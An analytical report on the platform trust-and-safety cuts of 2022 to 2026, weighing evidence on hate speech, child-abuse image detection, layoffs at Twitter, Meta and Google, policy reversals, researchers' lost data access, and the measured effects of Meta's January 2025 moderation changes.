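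New or newly active users can also boost hateful accounts by liking and retweeting their posts, without posting any hate themselves. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (Barrie, 2022) covers 961 accounts close to far-right networks that had paid for Twitter's blue verification tick. Compared with each account's own earlier tweets, and allowing for how often it posted, retweets rose 70% and likes 14% after the sale. Among 933 other accounts that had bought the tick, retweets rose 28% and likes 4%. Barrie attributes the difference to an influx of users who sympathised with Musk's views, but he could not rule out that Twitter's ranking software favoured these accounts. Researchers could test the role of newcomers by separately counting posts and likes from accounts that were active throughout.

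Musk's amnesty for suspended accounts came only in late November, so it can explain a continued rise in hateful posts but not its start. Some of the restored accounts were influential and had been suspended for promoting hate. X knows which accounts it restored, so it could count the hateful posts from them and the hateful replies from their followers.

Events outside Twitter also affected the counts. The largest spike in Hickey's data came in April 2023, during a boycott of the beer brand Bud Light over an advertisement featuring Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender woman. Excluding that week lowers the increase in hate posts from 49% to 44%, so the boycott does not explain most of the increase. Twitter also removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy that month, so the rise in transphobic posts that spring could have come from the boycott, the policy change, or both.

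For antisemitism, outside events are a stronger rival explanation. In October 2022 the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, posted threats against Jews, and Donald Trump complained that American Jews did not appreciate him enough. Jikeli and Soemer found that the daily average of tweets containing the word "Jews" rose from 23,508 between January and September to 55,862 between 1 October and 6 November. The highest peaks followed Ye's and Trump's remarks, and no peak occurred on the day of the takeover or the day after. Many of these tweets condemned antisemitism. In a random sample of 100 from 30 October, the researchers judged 18% antisemitic, compared with between 7% and 11% in samples from 2019 to 2021. Because the sample was small, the 18% figure has a wide uncertainty range, roughly 12% to 27%.

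The effects of the sale and of Ye's remarks are also hard to separate, because Twitter briefly restored his account and users then defended what he posted. The Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism's *Was antisemitism on the rise* (2023), which summarises the later published version of the research, identifies Ye as a main driver of the increase but describes the direct effect of Twitter's policy changes as unclear. Counting the same words on another platform over the same weeks would show how much of the increase was specific to Twitter.

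Weaker removal alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Twitter removed little hate before the cuts. Five months after posting, 20.4% of the hateful tweets in Tonneau's sample had gone, fewer than half of them because Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them. If Twitter had then stopped removing hateful tweets altogether, the number still online would have grown by about 26% (100 divided by 79.6), less than the 38% rise in Hickey's study. Open slurs might have disappeared more often than other hate, but Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that Twitter prioritised the clearest or most violent cases. People were therefore probably also posting more hate. The cuts could have encouraged them indirectly, for example if users saw that nobody was suspending abusive accounts, but that is harder to demonstrate than a fall in removals.

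The same study gives a reason to doubt that software could replace the missing staff. Tonneau and colleagues tested several classifiers, including a large language model released after 2022, and found no threshold that achieved both high precision and high recall. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets for human review, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score. In a simulation using Twitter's reported moderator numbers, combining this ranking with human review prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hate, on average, across six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese had almost no effective moderation. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Twitter's moderation of hate speech was thus poorly funded before Musk arrived, so cuts could do less damage to it than to the removal of scams, which disappeared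 far more often.

### X's argument about reach

Musk's main reply was that researchers were counting the wrong thing. On 23 November 2022 he tweeted that "hate speech impressions", the number of times users viewed hateful tweets, had fallen by a third from the level before the initial spike. Counting views is sound, since a post that nobody sees does little harm, and Meta also uses views to measure prevalence. But researchers could not check Musk's claim because Twitter did not give them data on impressions, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate objected in *The Musk Bump*.

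*Freedom of Speech Not Reach* (X, 2023) reports that posts X labels as hateful get 81% less reach than "healthy" posts. Both groups were measured under the new policy, so the figure does not show whether hate reached fewer people than before the sale. It also does not show how much of the gap the labels caused, because hateful posts were already less popular. In Hickey's data from before the sale, hateful posts averaged 2.4 likes, 74% fewer than the 9.3 for ordinary posts. Likes are an imperfect substitute for views, and Twitter was already limiting the reach of some tweets, but much of the 81% gap might have existed without the new labels. A fair test would compare similar posts with and without labels, ideally assigned at random.

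X also stated that more than 99.99% of views were of healthy content, which it defined as content that broke none of its rules. Any hateful post that X failed to identify as breaking its rules could count as healthy and, as with Meta's prevalence, looser rules would improve the figure.

Another comparison came from Sprinklr, a software company that Twitter hired or partnered with to assess hate speech. The Hindu reported in March 2023 that Sprinklr searched English-language tweets from January and February for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 tweets. Its model separated hateful uses of a slur from harmless ones. Hateful tweets received 67% fewer impressions per tweet than harmless ones. This, too, compares two groups of tweets from the same period. The analysis left out hateful images and used a narrower definition of hate than Twitter's. A user also pointed out in a Birdwatch Archive note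 (2023) that Twitter had chosen the slurs and had not published the list.

Sprinklr's one claim about change over time came in July 2023, when it estimated that hate speech had received 30% fewer impressions from January to May than before the sale, according to PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower* (2023). It put hate speech at 0.003% of the total, while Twitter's own estimate was 0.012%. Twitter promoted both estimates, and the fourfold gap between them shows how much the result depends on the definition of hate speech. Joe Mulhall of the campaign group HOPE not hate suggested that Twitter had improved its results by "moving the goal posts".

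The 30% fall is hard to reconcile with the independent evidence on likes. If hateful tweets had reached far fewer people, they should have collected fewer likes, but Hickey and colleagues found that their average rose from 2.4 to 2.7 likes. Antisemitic tweets in the ISD study went from 6.4 likes to 6 and from 1.2 retweets to 1, at most a slight decline. Twitter introduced its visible labels only in April 2023, after ISD had stopped collecting data and near the end of Hickey's study period, so neither study can rule out that the labels worked later. But both studies are evidence against the claim that Twitter had sharply reduced the reach of hate within weeks of the sale.

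Outsiders cannot settle the argument without access to view counts from before the sale, but they can survey users. In a University of Southern California survey cited by TheWrap's *Twitter CEO Denies Platform Is Toxic*, more people reported seeing content that was "bad for the world" on Twitter than on Facebook, Snapchat or TikTok. The survey measures users' experience directly, but because it compares platforms, it does not show what changed at Twitter.

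### Child sexual abuse material

Detecting known images of child sexual abuse requires far less judgement than detecting hate. PhotoDNA, a widely used program, converts an image into a digital signature and compares it with the signatures of images that experts have identified as abuse. A platform that checks uploads properly should block nearly all of these images, so even a few on public profiles point to a fault.

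In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre, found that Twitter was missing known child sexual abuse images. It was investigating accounts, apparently run by minors, that sold sexual images of themselves. *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (Thiel, 2023) describes these accounts. The researchers ran PhotoDNA on about 100,000 tweets from 12 March to 20 May and found more than 40 known images, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). They sent the images, without viewing them, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, called screening for known images one of the most basic protections and said it "did not seem to be working", according to Catholic News Agency.

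The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* describes an "apparent and now resolved regression" in Twitter's image-matching program. Twitter's safety team fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, so the company could still repair a fault once told about it. The Observatory did not link the fault to the layoffs, and an ordinary software error could have caused it. But it appeared after Twitter had lost most of its safety engineers, and Twitter's own staff either had not found it or had not fixed it. I think this is better evidence of a weakened safeguard than the rise in slurs, because a change in users or in the news cannot stop an image-matching program from working.

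The 40 images can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole platform, because the tweets came from an investigation of people who trade such material. The trade was also larger on Instagram, which the Observatory identified as the most important platform for these sellers. After several companies acted against the trade, the Observatory checked Instagram and Twitter again in a smaller follow-up, *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*, and found that the network had changed its tactics.

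X later said it was investing in child safety. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the company described stricter enforcement, more training, automated reports to the US clearing house and a new partnership with Thorn, a nonprofit that supplies detection technology. In 2025 Thorn told NBC News that it had ended the contract because X had stopped paying recent invoices, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster*. X said it was moving to its own technology.

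NBC also reviewed hashtags associated with the material and concluded that the problem was, if anything, worse than when Musk took over. Such posts had appeared fewer than a dozen times an hour, but seemingly automated accounts were now posting them, some several times a minute, according to a passage quoted in *X Must Confront Child Sexual Abuse Material on Platform* (2025), by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns for stricter enforcement. A review of selected hashtags cannot measure how common the material is across X, and a few spammers can flood a hashtag. The review also did not compare detection before and after Thorn's contract ended, so it cannot show that losing Thorn made the problem worse. The unpaid invoices show that this safeguard still depended on X's budget even though an outside supplier provided it.

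## How the cuts spread to other platforms in 2023 and 2024

Meta announced its first mass layoff on 9 November 2022, five days after Twitter's. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, followed in January 2023. Each cut more jobs than Twitter had employees when it was sold. Neither published a breakdown by team, so most of what outsiders know about the cuts to safety staff comes from unnamed employees, former employees and a union.

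### What each company cut

Meta's first round of layoffs cut more than 11,000 jobs, or 13% of its workforce, according to the liberal watchdog group Media Matters. A second round in 2023 brought the total to about 21,000. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had hired many experts outside engineering and would return to "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles" (Duffy, 2023, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, CNN). People who write content rules or study extremist groups are seldom engineers, so this goal put them at particular risk. Meta would not tell CNN which teams it was cutting.

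Some of the cuts at Meta did become public. Shacknews' *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs* (2023) described layoffs in the security, privacy and integrity teams. Meta also abandoned a tool that would have let vetted experts and outside fact-checkers, such as the Associated Press, add comments at the top of suspicious articles on Facebook. Three unnamed people told CNBC that the layoffs had ended the project after about half a year of work, according to TheWrap's *Meta Layoffs Halt Development on Facebook Fact-Checking Project (Report)*. The existing fact-checking programme continued until Meta announced its end in the United States in January 2025.

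The January 2023 layoffs at YouTube reduced a small team of experts on misinformation policy. They left one employee in charge of misinformation policy worldwide, according to a person with knowledge of the decision cited in *Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants* (Myers and Grant, 2023). Google also laid off a third of Jigsaw, its unit working on misinformation, radicalisation and online abuse, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. Jigsaw built tools for others and did not moderate YouTube itself. Its tools included Perspective, the classifier that Hickey and colleagues used to count hateful posts on Twitter.

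Google later cut about a third of its Legal Investigations team, which answers requests for users' data from police and other authorities. 404 Media's *Google Laid Off Workers That Help Investigators During School Shootings and Kidnappings* attributes the figure to a union, which said the team had fewer than 100 people before the layoff. Losses of this size are hard to notice in a total of 12,000, but they can remove most of a company's expertise on a subject.

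Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, laid off some of its trust-and-safety staff in early 2023. A former employee told Duffy that the company felt comfortable cutting its own staff because it had recently hired more outside workers to handle user reports. The employee objected that outsourced teams are less useful for working out what the rules should be. Twitter had also kept most of its contract moderators while losing most of its policy staff.

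TikTok made further cuts in February 2025, when it began laying off trust-and-safety staff around the world, although its chief executive had pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on this work (Ascott, 2025, *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*).

Free Press (2023), a US group that campaigns for stricter moderation, put the job losses at Meta, Twitter and YouTube at more than 40,000, many of them in trust and safety. That total evidently covers all jobs at the companies. Meta's 21,000, Alphabet's 12,000 and the roughly 5,000 people who had left Twitter by January 2023 add up to about 38,000, not counting contractors. The Shorenstein Center presents the 40,000 as layoffs that "severely diminished" trust-and-safety teams. The number of safety jobs lost must be much smaller, and neither Meta nor Alphabet has disclosed it.

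### Which rules they reversed

In December 2020 YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud or errors in past US presidential elections. It stopped on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023), YouTube conceded that the removals had curbed some misinformation but said they could also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence" or other harm. YouTube was better placed than anyone to support that claim with data, but when a reporter asked how it had reached this judgement, a spokesperson referred them to the statement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

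The reversal was narrower than some of its critics implied. YouTube still prohibited false information about when, where and how to vote, false claims that could discourage people from voting, and incitement to interfere with an election. YouTube also acted later than Twitter and Meta, which had already dropped most of their restrictions on election denial, as Columbia Journalism Review pointed out. Twitter announced its change in January 2022, nine months before Musk bought the company.

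X and Meta also loosened their rules on political advertising. X accepted political ads for the first time since 2019, and Meta let political advertisers question the result of the 2020 election, according to MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads* (2023).

Several platforms also restored suspended accounts. According to Axios' *Big Tech rolls back misinformation measures ahead of 2024* (2023), Twitter brought back prominent election deniers in January 2023. Meta readmitted Donald Trump to Facebook and Instagram early that year but threatened him with heavier penalties for new violations. It lifted its remaining restrictions on him in 2024, before the election, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*.

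Free Press reviewed the three companies' policy changes, layoffs and reinstatements between November 2022 and November 2023 and counted 17 policies that the companies had eliminated. Its announcement does not define what counts as one policy. The Shorenstein Center's examples include a Meta setting that lets users vary how much they see of content that fact-checkers have rated false, looser labels on Meta's political ads, and X's removal of a button for reporting election disinformation in the United States. The count gives changes as different as these equal weight and leaves out any new protections, so it can help show the direction of policy but cannot measure how much protection users lost.

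A July 2023 review by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reached a milder conclusion than Free Press. Wenn (2023) compared election misinformation policies at YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta and found most of them unchanged since the 2022 midterm elections, although enforcement was inconsistent and layoffs had hindered fact-checking. Both findings can be true because Free Press covered more kinds of rules and a longer period. Wenn's findings also show that counting written rules can understate a decline, because a company can keep a rule while losing the people who enforce it.

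### Pressure to cut costs

Technology companies grew quickly during the pandemic and then slowed. Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in November 2022 that he had wrongly expected the surge in online activity to last. Alphabet's profit for the third quarter of 2022 fell 26% from a year earlier, to $13.9 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet let go 12000 employees amid broader tech layoffs* (2023). That November the investment fund TCI wrote to Alphabet demanding lower costs. TCI complained that the company's headcount had grown 20% a year since 2017, Fortune (2023) reported. Alphabet announced its layoffs two months after the letter.

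Cost pressure is a good explanation for the layoffs as a whole, because they reached far beyond safety teams. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 97,171 job cuts in the technology sector in 2022, up 649% from the year before. Blackwell cites more than 660,000 layoffs at technology companies worldwide since April 2022. The Trust & Safety Professional Association estimates that just over 100,000 people work in trust and safety, so the great majority of those laid off cannot have been safety staff.

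It is less clear that cost pressure explains why companies cut particular safety teams. TCI's letter singled out Alphabet's experimental businesses, such as driverless cars, which were losing an estimated $6 billion a year. Alphabet made a quarterly profit of $13.9 billion and could have afforded more than one expert on misinformation policy. Jackson (2025) similarly argues in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* that the industry's enormous spending on AI suggests its finances were never that dire.

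A profitable company can still cut work that brings in no revenue. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Participants frequently said that colleagues saw them as a cost centre or as people who blocked new products. If executives shared that view, they would have been more likely to cut safety teams than product teams when they had to save money.

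Safety spending had also failed to protect the companies' reputations. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that the companies kept getting only criticism, and that at some point executives ask, "is this worth the investment?" The companies had built these teams in the 2010s partly in response to public embarrassment, but by Harbath's account, executives in 2023 had less reason to believe that more staff would prevent it.

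### Political pressure

American conservatives had accused platforms of censorship for years. In 2020, two years before the layoffs, social media sites blocked a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, fearing that the story was fraudulent or contained illegally obtained information. According to Axios, platforms became more cautious about restricting content after the resulting dispute.

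The pressure increased when Republicans won control of the House of Representatives. In February 2023 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the heads of Alphabet, Meta and three other technology companies for their communications with the government about content moderation. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) says his hearings chilled speech at platforms and universities. YouTube's reversal on election claims came less than four months after the subpoenas, and its stated concern about political speech resembled the Republicans' complaint, but neither fact establishes that the committee caused the change.

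The attacks also reached individual employees. From December 2022, Musk gave selected journalists internal documents about Twitter's past moderation decisions, which they published as the "Twitter Files". Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* reports that trust-and-safety workers then received death threats and rape threats, and that some had to flee their homes after strangers published their personal details. This gave workers at other companies a reason to avoid attention, and some people withdrew interviews they had already given for the article.

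A 2022 lawsuit against the Biden administration added legal risk. Missouri and Louisiana argued that federal officials had coerced platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 a judge barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech. The Supreme Court overturned the order in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had the right to sue. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. By then the case had affected a safeguard outside the companies. Meta said in November 2023 that in July federal agencies had stopped sending it tips about foreign influence campaigns.

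A letter Zuckerberg sent to Jordan in August 2024 is the most direct sign that the campaign affected an executive. He wrote that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Meta over COVID-19 posts, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. But Jordan was investigating Meta, so the letter is better evidence that the company wanted to satisfy his committee than of why it made its earlier decisions.

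Political pressure explains the changes to rules better than it explains the layoffs. YouTube could have saved very little money by ending a rule that had led to only tens of thousands of removals in two and a half years, and most of Alphabet's 12,000 layoffs had no obvious political purpose. Misinformation policy faced both financial and political pressure, because it brought in no revenue and drew hostility from politicians. Within six months, YouTube lost both its misinformation specialists and one of its main rules on the subject.

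### Whether other companies followed Musk

Katie Paul, who directs the research group Tech Transparency Project, told Duffy that Twitter "making the first move provided cover" for the others. *Black in Moderation* similarly says Musk paved the way for mass cuts, and Platformer says he inspired Zuckerberg to follow on a smaller scale. All three base this claim mainly on the order of events.

The order of events only partly supports the view that other platforms followed Musk's example. Meta is very unlikely to have planned its 11,000 layoffs in the five days after Twitter's. Alphabet's investors had their own reasons for demanding savings, and Twitter and Meta had both relaxed their rules on election denial before Musk took over Twitter.

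Zuckerberg himself provided better evidence in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that Musk's changes at Twitter had probably been good for the industry, because other executives had thought such changes were right but had been shy about making them. This is nearly the same as Paul's claim, and Zuckerberg runs the company she had in mind. But he was talking about a leaner organisation with fewer managers between engineers and the chief executive, and he did not say that Twitter's treatment of its safety staff had encouraged anyone.

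According to Jackson's summary of Citron and Waldman's history, platforms had built up their moderation partly by watching peers and competitors. That is another reason to think they might have copied each other's cuts. Internal planning documents could confirm this if they showed executives citing Twitter when deciding which safety teams to shrink.

For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 trust-and-safety professionals about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. One thought that a number of companies were "trying to test the boundaries of how little moderation they can do" around elections, according to Jackson's *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (2025). Another said that a chief executive's job is to maximise shareholder value, so he would do the right thing only if it also served that goal. Others still believed that safety paid for itself, because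 advertisers refuse to appear beside white supremacist posts.

These are informed opinions, but they aren't direct evidence of what executives at Meta or YouTube intended. Shulruff and Menking describe Moran's interviewees as coming from gaming companies, online marketplaces and AI platforms. Moran's study provides stronger evidence about the workers' own experience. It found that disturbing material, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding of the work together harmed their well-being.

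The abstract of *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, also reports that many companies are giving the work lower priority and that the people doing it lack the visibility, resources and authority to do it meaningfully. In Shulruff and Menking's sample, 45 of the 47 participants still worked in trust and safety or a related area of technology, so the study offers little evidence about people whom the layoffs drove out. Workers at the 2025 TrustCon conference, however, told Platformer that their jobs had stayed mostly the same despite the policy changes, and that new laws had made their employers pay more attention to child safety.

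### The loss of outside observers

Researchers outside the platforms can catch problems that a weakened safety team misses, as the Stanford Internet Observatory did with Twitter in 2023. Between 2021 and 2024, many of these researchers lost data access, funding or institutional support.

In 2023, Twitter set a price for its application programming interface (API), which researchers' software used to collect posts. In *Testimony of Nora Benavidez*, Benavidez (2023) told Canada's parliament on behalf of Free Press that the price made access almost impossible for researchers. She added that the major platforms require researchers to have a university affiliation and to give notice of what they intend to publish, which in her view lets a company refuse access to studies it dislikes. Platforms had begun restricting researchers' access before Musk bought Twitter. In 2021, Facebook cut off New York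 University's Ad Observatory, which was studying political advertising on Facebook.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta restricted its replacement, the Meta Content Library, to approved researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, which excluded most newsrooms.

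X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for collecting public posts in breach of X's terms of service, and Media Matters over reports that large brands' ads had appeared next to antisemitic posts. A judge dismissed the suit against the Center in March 2024. Free Press warned that such lawsuits could deter other researchers, because defending a case is expensive even for the winner.

Congress also put pressure on universities. In 2023 Jordan's committee demanded documents from leading academics and accused them of helping to suppress conservative speech. The Stanford Internet Observatory was among its targets. In June 2024 news organisations reported that Stanford was winding the Observatory down after its founding director and other staff had left. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre and said that work on child safety would continue. Some of the Observatory's projects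 survived, including the academic journal it had launched, which was still appearing in April 2026 under the name of another Stanford centre.

The Observatory did not depend on any platform's budget, but it weakened in the same period as the platform teams whose work it checked. Jordan's committee had investigated both. Outside oversight can protect against cost-cutting at a company but still be vulnerable to a political campaign against moderation in general.

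### What outsiders could still measure

Researchers can survey users without a platform's permission. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California repeatedly asks Americans about their experiences on different platforms. The Shorenstein Center cites the Neely Center's finding that a third of Twitter and Facebook users encountered harmful content there, most often about politics. The figure is a useful check on the companies' own prevalence estimates because it does not depend on their rules. It cannot show by itself that users' experiences got worse after the layoffs, since that would require answers to the same questions from before November 2022.

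Another method is to submit prohibited material and see whether a platform accepts it. Global Witness, a campaign group, and New York University researchers submitted ads containing false election information. TikTok bans all political ads but failed to detect 90% of those submitted. The Shorenstein Center lists this test among studies of the effects of trust-and-safety cuts, but Global Witness published it in October 2022, days before Musk bought Twitter. The result is therefore a baseline, showing how poor one safeguard already was.

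Global Witness ran a similar test in October 2024, and TikTok accepted four of eight ads. The sample was small and the ads differed from those in 2022, so the test cannot establish that TikTok's ad screening had improved, but it gives no sign that the screening had become worse.

Many observers expected the cuts to matter most in 2024, when a large part of the world's population could vote in national elections. The Center for American Progress' *Protecting Democracy Online* (2023) judged platforms "less prepared" for so many major elections "than perhaps ever before". The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a campaign group, warned that platforms were not ready for an "election tsunami", according to The Jakarta Post's *Tech giants roll back misinformation curbs ahead of 2024 polls* (2023). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (2024) expected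 the spread of false and hateful posts on social media to be a bigger threat than the creation of fakes with AI.

The platforms continued to enforce their election rules. In 2024, X suspended nearly 1,000 fake Russian accounts, according to Pitt Cyber's timeline. Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and YouTube told Free Press that they would moderate content in languages other than English, though a pledge is weak evidence of how many people a company assigned to the work.

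The NYU Stern Center's expectation about AI held up. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. But this figure is a share, so it doesn't show whether the total amount of misinformation had grown since 2020.

Romania's 2024 presidential election came closest to the disaster campaigners had predicted. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round that December after intelligence reports described a coordinated campaign on TikTok for Călin Georgescu, the far-right candidate who had finished first. The case shows that a platform can fail badly in an election, but it does not establish that layoffs caused the failure. TikTok was not one of the three companies whose cuts Free Press had counted, and the 2022 ad test had already found serious gaps in its enforcement.

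To test the broader prediction, researchers would have to compare how many people saw election falsehoods on the same platforms in 2020 and 2024. Twitter's free data access and CrowdTangle were available for the 2020 election, but neither was available for the 2024 election.

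## Meta's rule and classifier changes of January 2025 and their measured effects

Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video on 7 January 2025 that Meta would moderate Facebook, Instagram and Threads less strictly. Meta's layoffs in 2022 and 2023 had reduced its safety staff, but the company had not announced any change in what it wanted to catch. This time, Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Israel National News reported that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, later quoted that phrase against him. Meta has kept publishing enforcement figures, so outsiders can follow the effects for longer than they could at Twitter.

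### What Meta announced

The announcement contained five main changes:

- Meta would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's, in which users add context to misleading posts and other users rate what they write.
- It would narrow its rules on hate speech, now called "hateful conduct", and drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. The new text allows users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.
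- Its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism and child exploitation. For milder violations, Meta would rely more on users to report a post before it acted.
- Those systems would need more confidence that a post broke a rule before they removed it.
- Meta would stop limiting political content in people's feeds and start recommending it again.

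One decision thus loosened the written rules, the classifiers and an outside check on false claims together.

Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, said that governments and "legacy media" had pushed platforms to censor more and more. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "limiting legitimate political debate and censoring too much trivial content", as quoted in WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Meta had some evidence that it was removing too much. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate leaves out action against large spam attacks.

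People outside Meta agreed that the problem was real. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the company's admission that automated flagging had caused "all sorts of mistakes", and pointed to a report that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Inserra (2025), a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, praised the whole package in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, arguing that the changes supported a culture of freer expression.

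Meta announced the changes thirteen days before Trump took office, and The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, notes that many people saw the decision as an attempt to appease his administration. A high error rate is a good reason to raise thresholds, but it doesn't explain why Meta rewrote its hate speech rules, because removing an insult that the old rules prohibited was not an error. The rewriting fits the political explanation better. Ending fact-checking only in the United States fits either explanation, since a company might sensibly try a new system in one country first. AFP was still fact-checking for Meta in 26 languages in June 2026.

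Community Notes was a weaker replacement for professional fact-checking than it sounds. A note appears only if users with opposing political views agree that it is helpful, and 85% of notes on X never appear, according to Social Media Today. Notes that do appear can substantially reduce the spread of a false claim. But on the most divisive subjects, users may never reach that agreement, which a professional fact-checker's verdict did not require.

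### What a higher threshold does

Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. A classifier scores every post, and the company can set either a low or a high threshold for removal.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 800 | 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 400 | 55 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 200 | 500 |
| Precision | 67% | 90% |
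| Recall | 80% | 50% |

With the low threshold, 800 of 1,200 removals are correct, a precision of 67%. With the high threshold, 500 of 555 are correct, a precision of 90%. The company can truthfully announce that it has cut wrongful removals by 86%, from 400 to 55, but the number of rule-breaking posts it misses has risen from 200 to 500.

If every post gets the same number of views, prevalence (the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts) rises from 0.02% to 0.05%. Users then see two and a half times as much prohibited material, although a company could still describe both figures as low.

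Leaving up 300 crude insults to avoid removing 345 harmless posts might be reasonable, but the same trade-off would be much harder to defend if the 300 posts were death threats. Meta's distinction between severe and milder violations follows that logic.

A better classifier can raise precision without missing more posts. If a new one caught the same 800 posts and wrongly flagged only 90 others, precision would reach about 90%. Meta added signals to make some classifiers more accurate, but it also raised thresholds, required several layers of review before some removals, and switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. Switching a system off also ends its correct removals. Tonneau and colleagues had found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall for hate speech on Twitter, so Meta was likely to lose some correct removals, at least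 for hate speech.

### How much less Meta removed

In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Hateful content removals could have fallen because the classifiers caught less, the narrower rules prohibited less, or both.

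Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) analysis described in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. User reports, which Meta had expected to take over some of the work, rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, an increase equal to less than 3% of the fall in automatic removals.

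In early 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. The group also estimated that 277 million more harmful posts a year could appear on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The drop of 17.8 million automatic removals in six months comes to about 36 million a year, roughly an eighth of that forecast. The two figures may not cover exactly the same policies, but Meta reduced its automatic filtering rather than ending it.

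The proactive rate, or the share of removals that came before any user report, also fell. Social Media Today reported a first-quarter decline of 12% for bullying and 7% for hateful conduct, and said the decline for bullying had reached 20% by the third quarter. A fall would be expected after Meta decided to search less for violations.

Meta made exceptions to these changes for bullying of teenagers, which it continued to hide proactively, and for child sexual exploitation, where it did not cut back its search. Its reports of suspected exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The increase may reflect more abuse, better detection or both, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse in detection. Twitter, by contrast,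 had become worse at catching known abuse images after its cuts.

### The fall in mistakes

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, though Engadget noted that the company had not explained how it calculated that figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* put the reduction at more than 75%, and by the third quarter it exceeded 90%, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

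A company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement is no better, as Social Media Today pointed out. Precision avoids this problem because it measures the share of removals that were correct. Meta first published its precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

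Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, a precision of 80% to 90%. Precision has since improved by one to twelve percentage points, a much less dramatic change than a 75% or 90% cut in mistakes. If two in ten removals were wrong before and one in ten afterwards, a 75% cut in mistakes means that removals also fell by half. If one in ten was wrong both times, removals must have fallen by 75%. This check is rough, because Meta has published the cut in mistakes for the United States and precision for the whole world, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from removing less.

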